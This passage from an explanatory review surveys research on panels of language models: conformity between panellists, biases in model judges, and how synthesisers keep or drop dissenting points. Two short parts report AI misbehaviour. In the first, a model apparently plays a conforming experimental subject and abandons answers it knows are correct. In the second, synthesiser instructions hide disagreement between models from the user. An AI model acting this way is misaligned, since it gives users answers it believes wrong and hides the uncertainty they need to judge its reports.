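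Wu and colleagues also found that panellists that began a round in a correct majority were still right at the end more than 97 percent of the time. Among those that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6 percent. The researchers attribute the failures to recover to pressure from the majority. But a panellist in a wrong majority has also given a wrong answer itself, and may stay wrong because it can't solve the puzzle.

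Panellists that start with the correct answer provide a better test. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other panellist shared it, and less likely as more panellists agreed with it. The size of the effect varied greatly between models and subjects. The model that warned about diuretics also held a correct answer that no other panellist shared. But when only one model answers correctly, the question is probably hard, and that model might have changed its answer even without seeing the others.

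### False feedback for models

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing the other panellists' answers, as others did with the Air Force officers. Hao and colleagues varied how many of four supposed panellists gave GPT-4o the correct answer. When none did, its accuracy was 5.6 percent. A lone correct dissenter raised this to 14.0 percent, two correct panellists to 61.2 percent, and three to 89.2 percent.

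Newer models also follow the answers of invented panels. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill a gap in a sentence such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled", to measure which words it favoured and how strongly. They then turned pairs of words into multiple-choice questions and told the model that up to ten other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less.

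When the model had often written that word unprompted, one invented participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, words the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite gained 30 points, while words with a very different meaning gained nothing. Five participants were enough to produce nearly all of the effect. Several words could fit, so following the group was not necessarily a mistake.

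These results suggest that a synthesiser's errors between rounds would do most harm when they are plausible. Panellists would probably not believe a summary claiming that the panel thinks ibuprofen cures kidney disease, but they might believe one claiming that all three models consider an occasional dose safe, because it is much closer to what they might have written themselves.

A false explanation can make a model more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In another of Hao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from a single supposed panellist 64 percent of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87 percent when it also saw a plausible but false explanation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20 and 37 percent. The researchers chose cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so ordinary rates should be lower.

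### Whether models conform for the same reasons as people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge which of three lines matched another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People followed the actors about 32 percent of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with line judgements and questions of knowledge and logic. When seven invented peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it 13.3 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent when they reasoned before answering.

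Models, like people, are more likely to follow a majority from their own group. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4 percent of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2 percent of the time. An earlier experiment on people found the same pattern at higher rates, with 58 percent following their own group and 8 percent following the other.

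A single ally affects models differently than it affects people. When one of Asch's actors gave the right answer, conformity fell from about 32 to 5.5 percent. For the models, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other group, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent on average. Designers therefore can't assume that adding one reliable dissenter to a panel will reduce conformity as it does among people.

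Psychologists distinguish between conforming because others may know something (informational influence) and conforming to be accepted (normative influence). In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for normative influence by asking models to vote on whether a banana or an apple would look better in a room, a question with no right answer. Four of six models followed the others more when the ballot was public instead of anonymous, and five followed them more when told that the vote would affect their evaluation.

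Fear of rejection explains this behaviour in people but probably doesn't in models, because a model has no standing in the group to lose. The models may instead be reproducing how people in their training text behave in such situations.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed a wrong majority about the lengths of lines when the task had no label. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the majority 83.3 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. It may have recognised the experiment and played the part of a conforming subject, or treated the name as an instruction. Two Llama models almost never followed the majority under either prompt, so this doesn't explain conformity in general, but it does show that results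 on a famous test can reflect what a model has read about the test.

The remedy depends on why models conform. If names, group labels and talk of evaluation make them conform, a designer can remove those cues, much as the Delphi method hides who gave which answer. Telling models to be more independent is less promising. When Hao and colleagues did this in the cases where answers were most likely to change, it reduced both good and bad switches and didn't detectably improve accuracy.

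### Saving the first answers

Whatever the cause, a system that lets its panellists interact should save each panellist's first answer and reasons before any of them sees another's. Asking again later can't reliably recover these answers, because a model may answer differently the second time even without outside influence. Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting independent judgements first.

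The system should also save each later round and anything a synthesiser tells the panel between rounds, since the synthesiser's mistakes can carry over into later answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a Delphi in which models play both the experts and the facilitator. When the models' estimates of ransomware risk differed from those of human experts, Lorenz and Fritz used the saved reasoning to trace the gap to an ambiguous question, which they reworded before running the panel again.

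With a full record, an investigator can also see how agreement came about. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the positions in each round to calculate whether one panellist drew the others towards it and whether disagreement collapsed suddenly. For example, if the standard deviation of the panel's opinions falls from 1.6 to 0 over a debate, and 1.2 of that fall happens in one round, three-quarters of the convergence was sudden. A good argument could cause such a collapse, so the investigator still has to read what the panellists wrote in that round.

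An aggregator that receives the models' first and final answers can report that one model warned about diuretics and later withdrew the warning. It shouldn't present the warning as current dissent, since the model may have had a good reason to drop it. But the woman with the sore back would at least learn that a model had mentioned diuretics.

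## Experiments on models that judge which answer wins

When a panel ends up split, a majority vote discards the minority's answer, but a judge can choose it. How much a judge could gain this way depends on how often the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), He, Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 benchmark questions separately and then debate each one for two rounds. The panel finished with a two-to-one split on 686 questions (39.1 percent). In 175 of those splits (25.5 percent), the dissenter had the right answer.

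A judge that picked the correct answer whenever any panel member gave it would have raised the panel's accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent. How often the dissenter was right varied a lot by subject. It was right in 14 percent of splits on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and in 47 percent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

### When overturning the majority pays

Siding with every dissenter would have gained 175 right answers and lost 511. Letting a judge overturn the majority helps only if the judge is more accurate than the majority on split questions. Suppose a panel splits on 100 questions, the dissenter is right on 25 of them, and a judge picks the right side 72 percent of the time. The judge sides with 18 of the 25 right dissenters but also overturns 21 of the 75 right majorities, so the panel gets three fewer right answers than it would have without the judge.

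GPT-4o failed this test when He et al. had it read the full debates and rule on every case where the panel split. It overturned 164 majorities, 70 rightly and 94 wrongly, and the panel's accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. GPT-4o did better than chance, since 42.7 percent of its overturns were right, compared with 25.5 percent for overturning at random. But He et al. calculated that more than half had to be right to improve the panel's accuracy.

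Their own method uses a small statistical classifier instead of a judge:

1. A program extracts 22 features from the record of each split debate. Ten describe how the panellists argued, such as whether the dissenter held out and how much support each side's reasoning attracted. Four describe the votes. The other eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning, which it makes without seeing the correct answer.
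2. The classifier, a collection of decision trees trained on splits with known answers, converts the features into a probability that the dissenter is right.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the system gives the dissenter's answer. Otherwise it keeps the majority's.

The classifier overturned only 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly (81.2 percent), and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. This gain came from overturning majorities sparingly, and 136 of the 175 correct dissenters remained outvoted.

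The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, while the classifier learned from labelled examples and could keep the majority answer when uncertain. He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then used to measure the gain. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. They also count the majority as right whenever the dissenter is wrong, although both can be wrong on a multiple-choice question. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy, so GPT-4o may have done less damage than the figures suggest.

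A system can also overturn majorities without labelled examples. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 answers to each question from one small model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, but a group whose own answers vary passes much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. A minority of consistent groups can therefore outvote a majority of inconsistent ones. On questions where fewer than 12 of the 16 groups agreed, this method beat the majority vote 366 times and lost to it 185 times. Accuracy on the whole test rose from 40.7 to 42.2 percent. All the disagreement came from random variation in one model's answers, so the result may not hold for panels of different models.

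### Comparing answers where their reasoning splits

A plain judge reads several long answers and picks one. AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, gives the judging model a narrower task:

1. It breaks each panellist's reasoning into short steps.
2. It builds a tree from the steps, one panellist at a time. A step that means nearly the same as one already at that point joins it, and a different step starts a new branch.
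3. At each fork, the judging model sees the steps that the branches share and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder arithmetic and logic and the fewest unsupported assumptions.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork, and so on to a final answer. It can keep a second branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One panellist added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before converting them into pizzas. Another included a seventh person, Kate, although the problem gives only the friends' slices. Each answer read smoothly in full, but the mistakes were easy to find at the forks, where the answers diverged.

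Across four ways of running the panel and four benchmarks, majority voting averaged 56.3 percent, a plain judge 55.8 and AgentAuditor 59.5. AgentAuditor also used 45 percent fewer tokens than the plain judge because it didn't reread whole answers. The panellists were small open-weight models, and AgentAuditor's advantage shrank with better ones. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the advantage was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a weak Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 with a stronger Qwen model.

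The researchers also tested trivia questions, where many wrong answers are possible and an overturn can replace one wrong answer with another. The figures they give for how often each method overturned the vote, and with what success, imply these results for every 100 questions on which the panellists disagreed:

| Effect of overturning the vote | Plain judge | Trained AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|
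| Wrong answer replaced by the right one | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| Right answer replaced by a wrong one | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Net change in right answers | −2.6 | +6.7 |

Only 39 percent of AgentAuditor's overturns were correct, but it still improved accuracy because about half of them did no harm, replacing one wrong answer with another. The plain judge sided with correct dissenters more often than AgentAuditor did, but it lost that advantage by overturning too many correct majorities, as GPT-4o had.

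Part of AgentAuditor's advantage comes from training rather than from the tree. The researchers trained its judging model on forks where one branch led to the right answer. They included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so that the model couldn't learn to choose a branch by how many models supported it. AgentAuditor beat voting by 3.5 points on all the trivia questions with this training and by 1.1 points without it. The plain judge did 1.3 points worse than voting.

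A judge can choose only from the answers that the panellists gave. In 76 percent of the trivia questions that the vote got wrong, none of the three panellists had the right answer. On a harder set of questions that require several facts, the figure was 83 percent. Even a perfect judge would therefore have gained only about 10 points on the trivia questions and 12 on the harder set, close to the 10 points that He and colleagues calculated.

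### Choosing an answer or deliberating first

A designer could have the models argue about the answers before the judge chooses. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) tested this on 270 questions with drafts from five small models. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the first alternative, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts with the models' names removed, and in the second it scored them against set criteria. The third was a debate in which each draft had a model to defend it and GPT-4o chose the winner. The baseline won 82.5 percent of the time, while the debate, which did best of the alternatives, won 13.8 percent of the time.

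These figures are weak evidence on whether deliberation helps. GPT-4o picked the baseline's answer and then decided which method's answer was better, so it was grading its own choice. The ranking and the scoring relied on a weaker model. Kaushal and Singh suggest that deliberation loses information when models combine several drafts. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three alternatives returned one of the original drafts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku redid the scoring, it agreed with GPT-4o 68.4 percent of the time. The fairest conclusion is that picking an answer directly takes little compute and that a debate won't necessarily improve on it.

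Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead tested judges on questions with known answers. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A debate gives the judge more evidence, but also more persuasive writing in favor of the false statement.

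### Order

The best-studied bias in model judges is a preference for an answer because of its place in the list. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had judges choose between two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. After subtracting the share of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was sent twice, they found that swapping changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

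Order bias is bigger on hard questions, the ones that split panels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on three benchmarks. When the order of the answers was swapped, the median judge changed 9 percent of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat answers, and 17 percent on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively right answers. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge tested and also the most biased by order.

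Order also affects typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found that these cost about a thirty-seventh as much as ordinary judges from 2026, but all eight that they tested had an order bias. In the worst case, swapping the answers changed 24 of every 100 verdicts. The measured bias also depends on how the verdict is read. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied ordinary judges whose replies didn't open with a verdict. When they took the verdict from the probabilities for the first word, 89.7 percent of verdicts flipped after a swap, compared with 47.5 percent when they let the judge finish writing.

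Whether order hurts the dissenter depends on how the program lists the answers. If it groups them by support, the dissenter always comes last, so a judge that favours the first answer favours the majority. If it always lists the models in the same order, one model is always at a disadvantage. Shuffling removes both patterns, but in a single case, such as the woman with the sore back, the warning about diuretics can still land in a position the judge disfavours.

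The standard remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This is sensible because verdicts that change are nearly worthless. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the first verdict matched the reference answer on 60 to 69 percent of pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47 to 51 percent of pairs where it changed. However, if a system settles ties by majority vote, the dissenting answer has to win in both orders, while the majority answer has to win in only one. That is reasonable where the majority is right three times out of four, as in He's splits overall, but harsh on a subject like CommonsenseQA. With three answers, it takes at least three runs to put each answer in each position once.

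### Length and tone

Early judges tended to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in 21 judges, where the correlation between extra length and winning was at most 0.01. Lukassen and colleagues tested for it by padding one answer with redundant sentences. When they padded the better answer, all five of their judges from 2026 switched away from it more often than chance would explain, despite instructions to ignore length.

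The two results are compatible. In ordinary answers, extra length often comes with extra content, so a judge can penalise padding and still show no overall preference about length. A judge that penalises length may disadvantage dissenting answers, since "it depends on whether you take a diuretic, because..." needs more words than "yes". The usual remedies are to instruct the judge to penalise only unnecessary length, or to cut all answers to a fixed length. Cutting could remove dissent, because a qualification near the end of an answer would be cut first.

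Tone may be a bigger danger for warnings. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Across the tone and padding tests combined, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94 to 77 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97 to 84. In these questions both answers were factually correct and the "better" one was only clearer, so a judge could reasonably prefer the other after an emotional rewrite. But a panellist that writes about kidney injury in an alarmed tone may still lose to two calm ones because of its tone. A designer could ask all the panellists to answer in a neutral style, which at least wouldn't require another model to rewrite the dissent.

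### Names and family resemblance

A judge may also favour an answer because of who wrote it. Lukassen and colleagues labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model and the better one with the name of an old model. The labels did not mislead any of the five 2026 judges to a meaningful degree, but they misled three of the eight typed decision models. One of these, Tev1 4B, changed about 21% of its verdicts. Such a judge would put a dissenting model from a less famous company at a disadvantage.

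The standard remedy is to hide the models' names from the judge. Kaushal and Singh object that a model's identity is useful evidence of how reliable it is. This is true if the judge has the models' records on the kind of question being judged, but hiding the names may give better results if the judge has only their reputations to go on.

Masking does less to reduce a judge's preference for its own writing, because its style and usual arguments remain. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference, but their results with names can't show how large it is, because typed decision models write no answers. If the judge is also one of three panellists, each equally likely to be the dissenter, it will be in the majority two times out of three, so any preference for its own answer will hurt the dissenting answer more often than help it. A judge from a company with no model on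 the panel will resemble the panellists less, although errors are correlated across companies too.

### Deference to the majority

The bias most relevant to dissent is a preference for the majority view. To measure it, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that between 60 and 90 percent of people preferred the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary judge, changed 6 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. Two typed decision models built from it changed 26 and 27. None of the five 2026 judges that write explanations showed a clear bias on this test. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote in an explanation that popularity is not a measure of accuracy.

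However, an unsupported sentence about popularity is easy to dismiss, whereas a judge on a real panel reads two full answers that reach the same conclusion, often for similar reasons. In AgentAuditor's experiments on GSM8K problems where only a minority had the right answer, a plain judge chose it 6.7 percent of the time and AgentAuditor chose it 65.4 percent of the time. On competition mathematics, the plain judge chose it 72.7 percent of the time and AgentAuditor 81.8 percent, so plain judges don't always side with the majority.

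One remedy is to show the judge each distinct position once, without the number of supporters. AgentAuditor merges similar reasoning into one branch of a tree, but its instructions still give the number of panellists on each branch as a hint. Hiding the count discards useful evidence, since the majority is right in most splits. A designer could have the judge assess the arguments without the count, then use a separate rule, such as a threshold like the classifier's, to set how strong the case must be to overturn the vote. This rule would be open to inspection, unlike a judge's private weighing of numbers against reasons.

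### The split behind a correct choice

Nearly all these experiments score the judge by whether it picks the right or better answer. They don't test whether the user learns that the panel was split.

Knowing that the panel disagreed would help users even if the judge were good. On the trivia questions, unanimous panels were right 77 percent of the time. When the panellists disagreed, the trained AgentAuditor was right 51 percent of the time. The program compared the panellists' answers before the judge chose, so it could tell the user in one line whether they had agreed.

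How useful that line is depends on the subject. On the harder set of questions that require several facts, the panel was right 38 percent of the time when it was unanimous, and AgentAuditor was right 32 percent of the time when the panel disagreed. A label reading "all three models agree" would have reassured users about answers that were usually wrong.

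## Experiments on models that write the combined answer

Unlike a judge, a synthesiser can keep a good point from an answer it otherwise rejects, but it can also omit one from an answer it accepts. In one example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini had to combine the work of three software agents into a plan for a data system. One agent had specified that the system should keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The plan covered the servers and the flow of data, but mentioned neither rule. In another example, the same model left out a rule that one of two agents had labelled a "Critical Security Constraint".

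The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the fault, so the cases can't show how common it is. Measuring that requires listing what each panellist contributed and checking the list against the final text.

### A council that saves its notes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, did this for 100 research questions. The questions come from DRACO, a benchmark from Perplexity that covers finance, law, medicine, shopping and other subjects. The council splits the synthesiser's job in two:

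1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer the question separately and from memory, with no web search.
2. An analyst, Grok 4.6, reads the three answers under the labels A, B and C and writes detailed notes. These cover what each candidate claimed, where the candidates agree and conflict, their calculations and sources, and an outline for the final answer. Its instructions warn that agreement between candidates doesn't establish truth, and ask it to give reasons for leaving out unsupported claims.
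3. A writer, which is a separate call to Grok 4.6, receives the question and the notes but not the three answers. It writes the text for the user.

A point in a candidate's answer can therefore reach the user only through the notes, unless Grok can produce it without them. The notes are saved, so a reviewer can check whether the analyst or the writer dropped a point. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also had Grok 4.6 read the same three answers and write the final text in one step, which they call direct fusion.

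DRACO comes with a list of criteria for each question. Of the 3,934 criteria, 3,519 describe something a good answer should contain, and the rest describe faults. Another model, DeepSeek Flash, scored every answer on every criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present), without being told which system wrote the answer.

### Retention by support level

Wu and colleagues count an answer as making a wanted point if it scores at least 3 on that criterion. The point's support level, k, is the number of candidates that made it, from 0 to 3. The retention rate at each level is then:

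R(k) = (points made by exactly k candidates that are also in the final answer) ÷ (all points made by exactly k candidates)

| Candidates that made the point | Number of points | In the council's answer | In the direct-fusion answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The council lost 205 of the 419 points that only one candidate made (lone points), compared with 14 of the 1,585 that all three made. Lone points were 16 percent of the candidates' points but 68 percent of those the council lost. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95 percent interval for the survival rate of lone points runs from 45.6 to 56.5 percent. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 gives a similar pattern, with 54.9 percent of lone points surviving.

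The benchmark's writers wanted to see all of these points, so each loss made the answer worse by their standard. But Grok didn't have the criteria and had only its own knowledge to tell a valuable lone point from a mistake.

### Two cases traced through the notes

Wu and colleagues trace two questions from the candidates' answers to the final text. One was a request for an analysis of New Zealand's structural steel market. GPT supplied a table of employment by year, and Claude made the clearest proposal for estimating tonnage without an official series. The analyst instructed the writer to present GPT's table as "a triangulation range, not official". It also cautioned against combining the candidates' incompatible quantities for the same projects into "a false average" without stating the methods. The final answer included the caution about the table. It scored 88.1, while the candidates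 scored between 58.9 and 81.7.

The other question was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, and here the council scored 57.4, slightly below the worst candidate. It lost three points, each in a different way:

- Two candidates had ranked the insurers. The analyst deliberately excluded any ranking of Hiscox or Chubb as "best" without a comparison of their policy wordings, so the final answer gave conditional advice instead.
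- All three candidates had suggested asking insurers about anonymised past claims. The final answer kept the analyst's list of what to ask for almost word for word, but the judge gave it 2 because it didn't describe the request in the way the criterion required.
- Two candidates had scored full marks on whether a budget of €15,000 was enough. The final answer kept returning to its uncertainty about this and scored 1.

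Only the last of these looks like a fault in the synthesis, and it isn't one if the doubt about the budget was justified. In that case, the council's answer was the more honest one.

The two cases don't explain the main finding. All four points that Wu and colleagues trace in the steel question had a single supporter, and all four survived. The three lost points in the insurance question had two or three supporters. Neither case traces a single-supporter point that was lost, although there were 205 of them. Wu and colleagues published the notes and answers for all 100 questions, so someone else could check which of the 205 were left out deliberately and which by accident.

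### What the 51 percent measures

Some of the lost points may not have been in any candidate's answer. If the judge occasionally finds a point in an answer that doesn't contain it, it will usually make that mistake for only one of the three candidates. Most of these false points will therefore look like points made by a single candidate, and the council will appear to have lost them when the combined answer omits them.

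The bottom row of the table allows a rough estimate of this effect. The judge credited the council with 2.3 percent of the points it had credited to no candidate, and some of that credit was presumably deserved. If each candidate had the same 2.3 percent chance of being falsely credited with a point that nobody made, about 66 of the 419 lone points would be spurious. Excluding them would raise the council's retention of lone points to about 60 percent, still far below the 85.7 percent for points with two supporters.

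Borderline scores are harder to allow for. On one point about steel tariffs, the candidates scored 2, 3 and 2. This counts as a lone point, although all three candidates addressed it. The final answer scored 3, but if it had scored 2, the point would have counted as a complete loss.

A lone point may also be a detail that the other models left out, rather than dissent. Only GPT was credited with giving the year a stadium opened, but the other candidates didn't disagree about it. Two models left out the warning about diuretics, which changed what the woman with the sore back ought to do. The 51 percent averages over both kinds of omission, so these figures don't show whether synthesisers keep important warnings more or less often than stray details.

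The high rate for unanimous points also doesn't show that the synthesiser read carefully, because Grok might have written many of those points without seeing the candidates. Wu and colleagues had Grok answer every question alone, but they don't report how many points it made at each support level. That comparison would show how much of the 99.1 percent comes from Grok keeping the candidates' points and how much from knowledge it already shared with them.

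Finally, a faithful report also shows how much support each retained point had. The writer's instructions forbid it to mention the candidates, so the reader can't distinguish the 1,571 points that had three supporters from the 214 that had one.

### Whether the notes help

Across all 100 questions, the council averaged 70.98 points out of 100 and direct fusion averaged 69.12. The gap of 1.87 points has a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.48, so the notes appear to have helped modestly.

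However, the company that runs Grok returned two different version labels during the experiment. The council's answers all had one label, while direct fusion's had that label on 68 questions and the other on 32. On the 68 questions with matching labels, direct fusion scored 1.69 points higher and won 43 times to the council's 20. It follows that on the other 32 questions, the council scored about 9.4 points higher and won 29 times. A gap that large and concentrated looks more like a difference in the model or the service than a benefit of taking notes.

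Wu and colleagues caution that they chose the 68-question comparison after seeing the data, and that the labels don't reveal whether the underlying model had changed. A second judge, which scored 30 of the questions, also gave the council a higher average score, but it was scoring the same answers, so its scores don't resolve these problems. The council also used about three times as many output tokens as direct fusion, and its final answers were 16 percent longer, which made them more likely to include a wanted point.

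The retention rates for direct fusion also come from all 100 questions, so its 43.7 percent may partly reflect the same 32. The gap between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that saved notes protect lone points. The drop in retention from unanimous points to lone ones is much larger than that gap and occurs with both methods.

The council also hardly improved on its best member. Claude Opus 5 alone averaged 70.52, and the council and Claude each won 49 questions, with two ties. A user who had asked only Claude would have got an equally good answer from one call instead of five. The council beat GPT by 6.18 points and Gemini by 8.34, and scored far above Grok alone, which averaged 50.19. Synthesis here raised a weak writer to the level of the strongest candidate, which is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which candidate will be strongest. A perfect judge, choosing the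 best candidate for each question, would have scored 72.35.

### Synthesisers that find the minority's answer

Other experiments are more favourable to synthesisers, which often recover right answers that a vote would discard. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AggAgent, a system for questions that need long searches. Eight runs of the same model each search for an answer, using up to 100 tool calls. Together they produce far too much text for one model to read, so the aggregator has tools to fetch the final answers, search a run for a keyword, and read up to five steps of a run in full. It starts with the final answers, looks for disagreements, and checks them against what the searches returned.

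Lee and colleagues compared this with voting and with simpler kinds of synthesis. These are the results for one of their three models, GLM-4.7-Flash, on the benchmarks where voting is possible:

| Benchmark | Most common answer right | AggAgent right | At least one run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 32.7% | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (similar, with a fixed set of documents) | 59.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
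| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 26.5% | 37.4% | 51.0% |

On 26 percent of the BrowseComp questions, at least one run had the right answer but lost the vote. AggAgent closed nearly all of that gap, but less than half of the corresponding gap on the expert questions. It can occasionally reach a right answer that none of the eight runs gave, so not every gain comes from recovering a minority answer.

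AggAgent does well because it can check answers against the evidence the runs collected. It is instructed to "Count evidence, not trajectories", so one run that found the fact on a web page should outweigh seven that reasoned their way to something else. When Lee and colleagues hid the runs' written reasoning and left only their actions and search results, the average score fell by at most 2.8 points. The synthesiser in the ibuprofen case had only three opinions to go on, but one with access to the drug leaflet could settle the question about diuretics in the same way.

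An aggregator can check the evidence and still miss a correct minority answer. Lee and colleagues examined 19 of the expert questions on which at least one run of another model, MiniMax-M2.5, was right but AggAgent was wrong. In 68 percent of them, AggAgent had found the decisive evidence and then misread or ignored it.

The synthesiser's performance also depends on how much of the record it sees. On a set of difficult health questions, GLM's single runs averaged 8.7 points. A synthesiser that read all eight final answers scored 15.7, and AggAgent scored 28.0. A synthesiser that read a summary of each run scored 7.4, which was worse than a typical run. The summaries had left out detail that the combined answer needed.

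Training can make a synthesiser better at overruling a vote. *The Majority is not always right* describes AggLM, a model trained to review, correct and combine several solutions, with rewards for verifiably right answers. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) reports a method that recovers more of the right answers that voting misses, while keeping nearly all the answers that voting gets right.

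The advantage over voting is smaller in a comparison by researchers with no stake in synthesis. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its own method against Mixture-of-Agents, in which layers of synthesisers rewrite one another's work. With four small open models, Mixture-of-Agents answered 70.3 percent of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, against 69.0 percent for a majority vote. It did clearly better than the vote on medical cases (73.3 against 67.7 percent) and worse on stories about where people think an object is (47.1 against 52.0). The synthesisers had no search results to check for any of these questions.

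### Overturning a unanimous panel

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) argue in *Beyond Consensus* that most systems waste information by stopping when the panellists agree. They found that a synthesiser that reads the panellists' complete reasoning can recover the right answer even when every panellist gave the same wrong one. It also corrected more answers than it spoiled. They call this the aggregation paradox.

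A synthesiser can reach a conclusion that no panellist reached, because the panellists' reasoning can contain facts that their answers leave out. Suppose the woman with the sore back had written that she also takes hydrochlorothiazide. One model notes in its reasoning that this is a diuretic. Another notes that lisinopril, ibuprofen and a diuretic together can injure the kidneys, but doesn't notice that she takes a diuretic. All three models conclude that an occasional dose of ibuprofen is fine. A vote would return that conclusion, but a synthesiser that reads the reasoning can combine the two facts and warn her.

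Fadnavis and colleagues attribute their gains to this kind of assembly, in which the synthesiser takes correct steps from lines of reasoning that a vote would discard. Their system gives one model several rewordings of the same question to vary its reasoning, and always runs the synthesiser, even when the answers agree. They report that it outperformed panels of different models on science, mathematics and programming problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also designed their synthesiser, described in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, to produce correct answers from candidates that are all flawed.

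Overturning a unanimous answer is risky when unanimous panels are usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 unanimous answers are right. A synthesiser that corrects three of the ten wrong answers gains nothing overall if it also spoils three of the 90 right ones. Fadnavis and colleagues found a net gain on problems where a wrong answer often contains a visible mistake. A wrong answer to a question of medical judgement may not contain one.

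Overturning a unanimous view does not always correct a mistake, as List and Pettit's example of the employees and the safety device shows. But a mathematics problem, unlike the employees' decision, has a right answer that all the panellists were trying to find.

### More correct and less faithful

These successes are compatible with the finding that half of the lone points disappear. Lee and colleagues and Fadnavis and colleagues mostly count correct final answers, so a synthesiser can succeed by adopting one well-supported minority answer. Wu and colleagues count separate points in answers of several thousand words, where a synthesiser can get the main conclusion right and still omit dozens of details.

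The results also give little evidence of whether the user learns of the disagreement. A synthesiser can choose the right side in every dispute and hide the dispute itself, which makes its report more correct but less faithful. AggAgent's instructions for long reports require something close to this. They warn the model against ignoring a minority, but they also say, "If candidates disagree, do not hedge", and forbid any mention of the candidates.

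With such instructions, the woman might get the warning about diuretics as though all three models had given it. The wrong answers sound as confident as the right ones. With GLM-4.7-Flash, AggAgent was wrong on 44 percent of the BrowseComp questions, and a user who read only its answers couldn't have picked out the wrong ones by looking for signs of disagreement.

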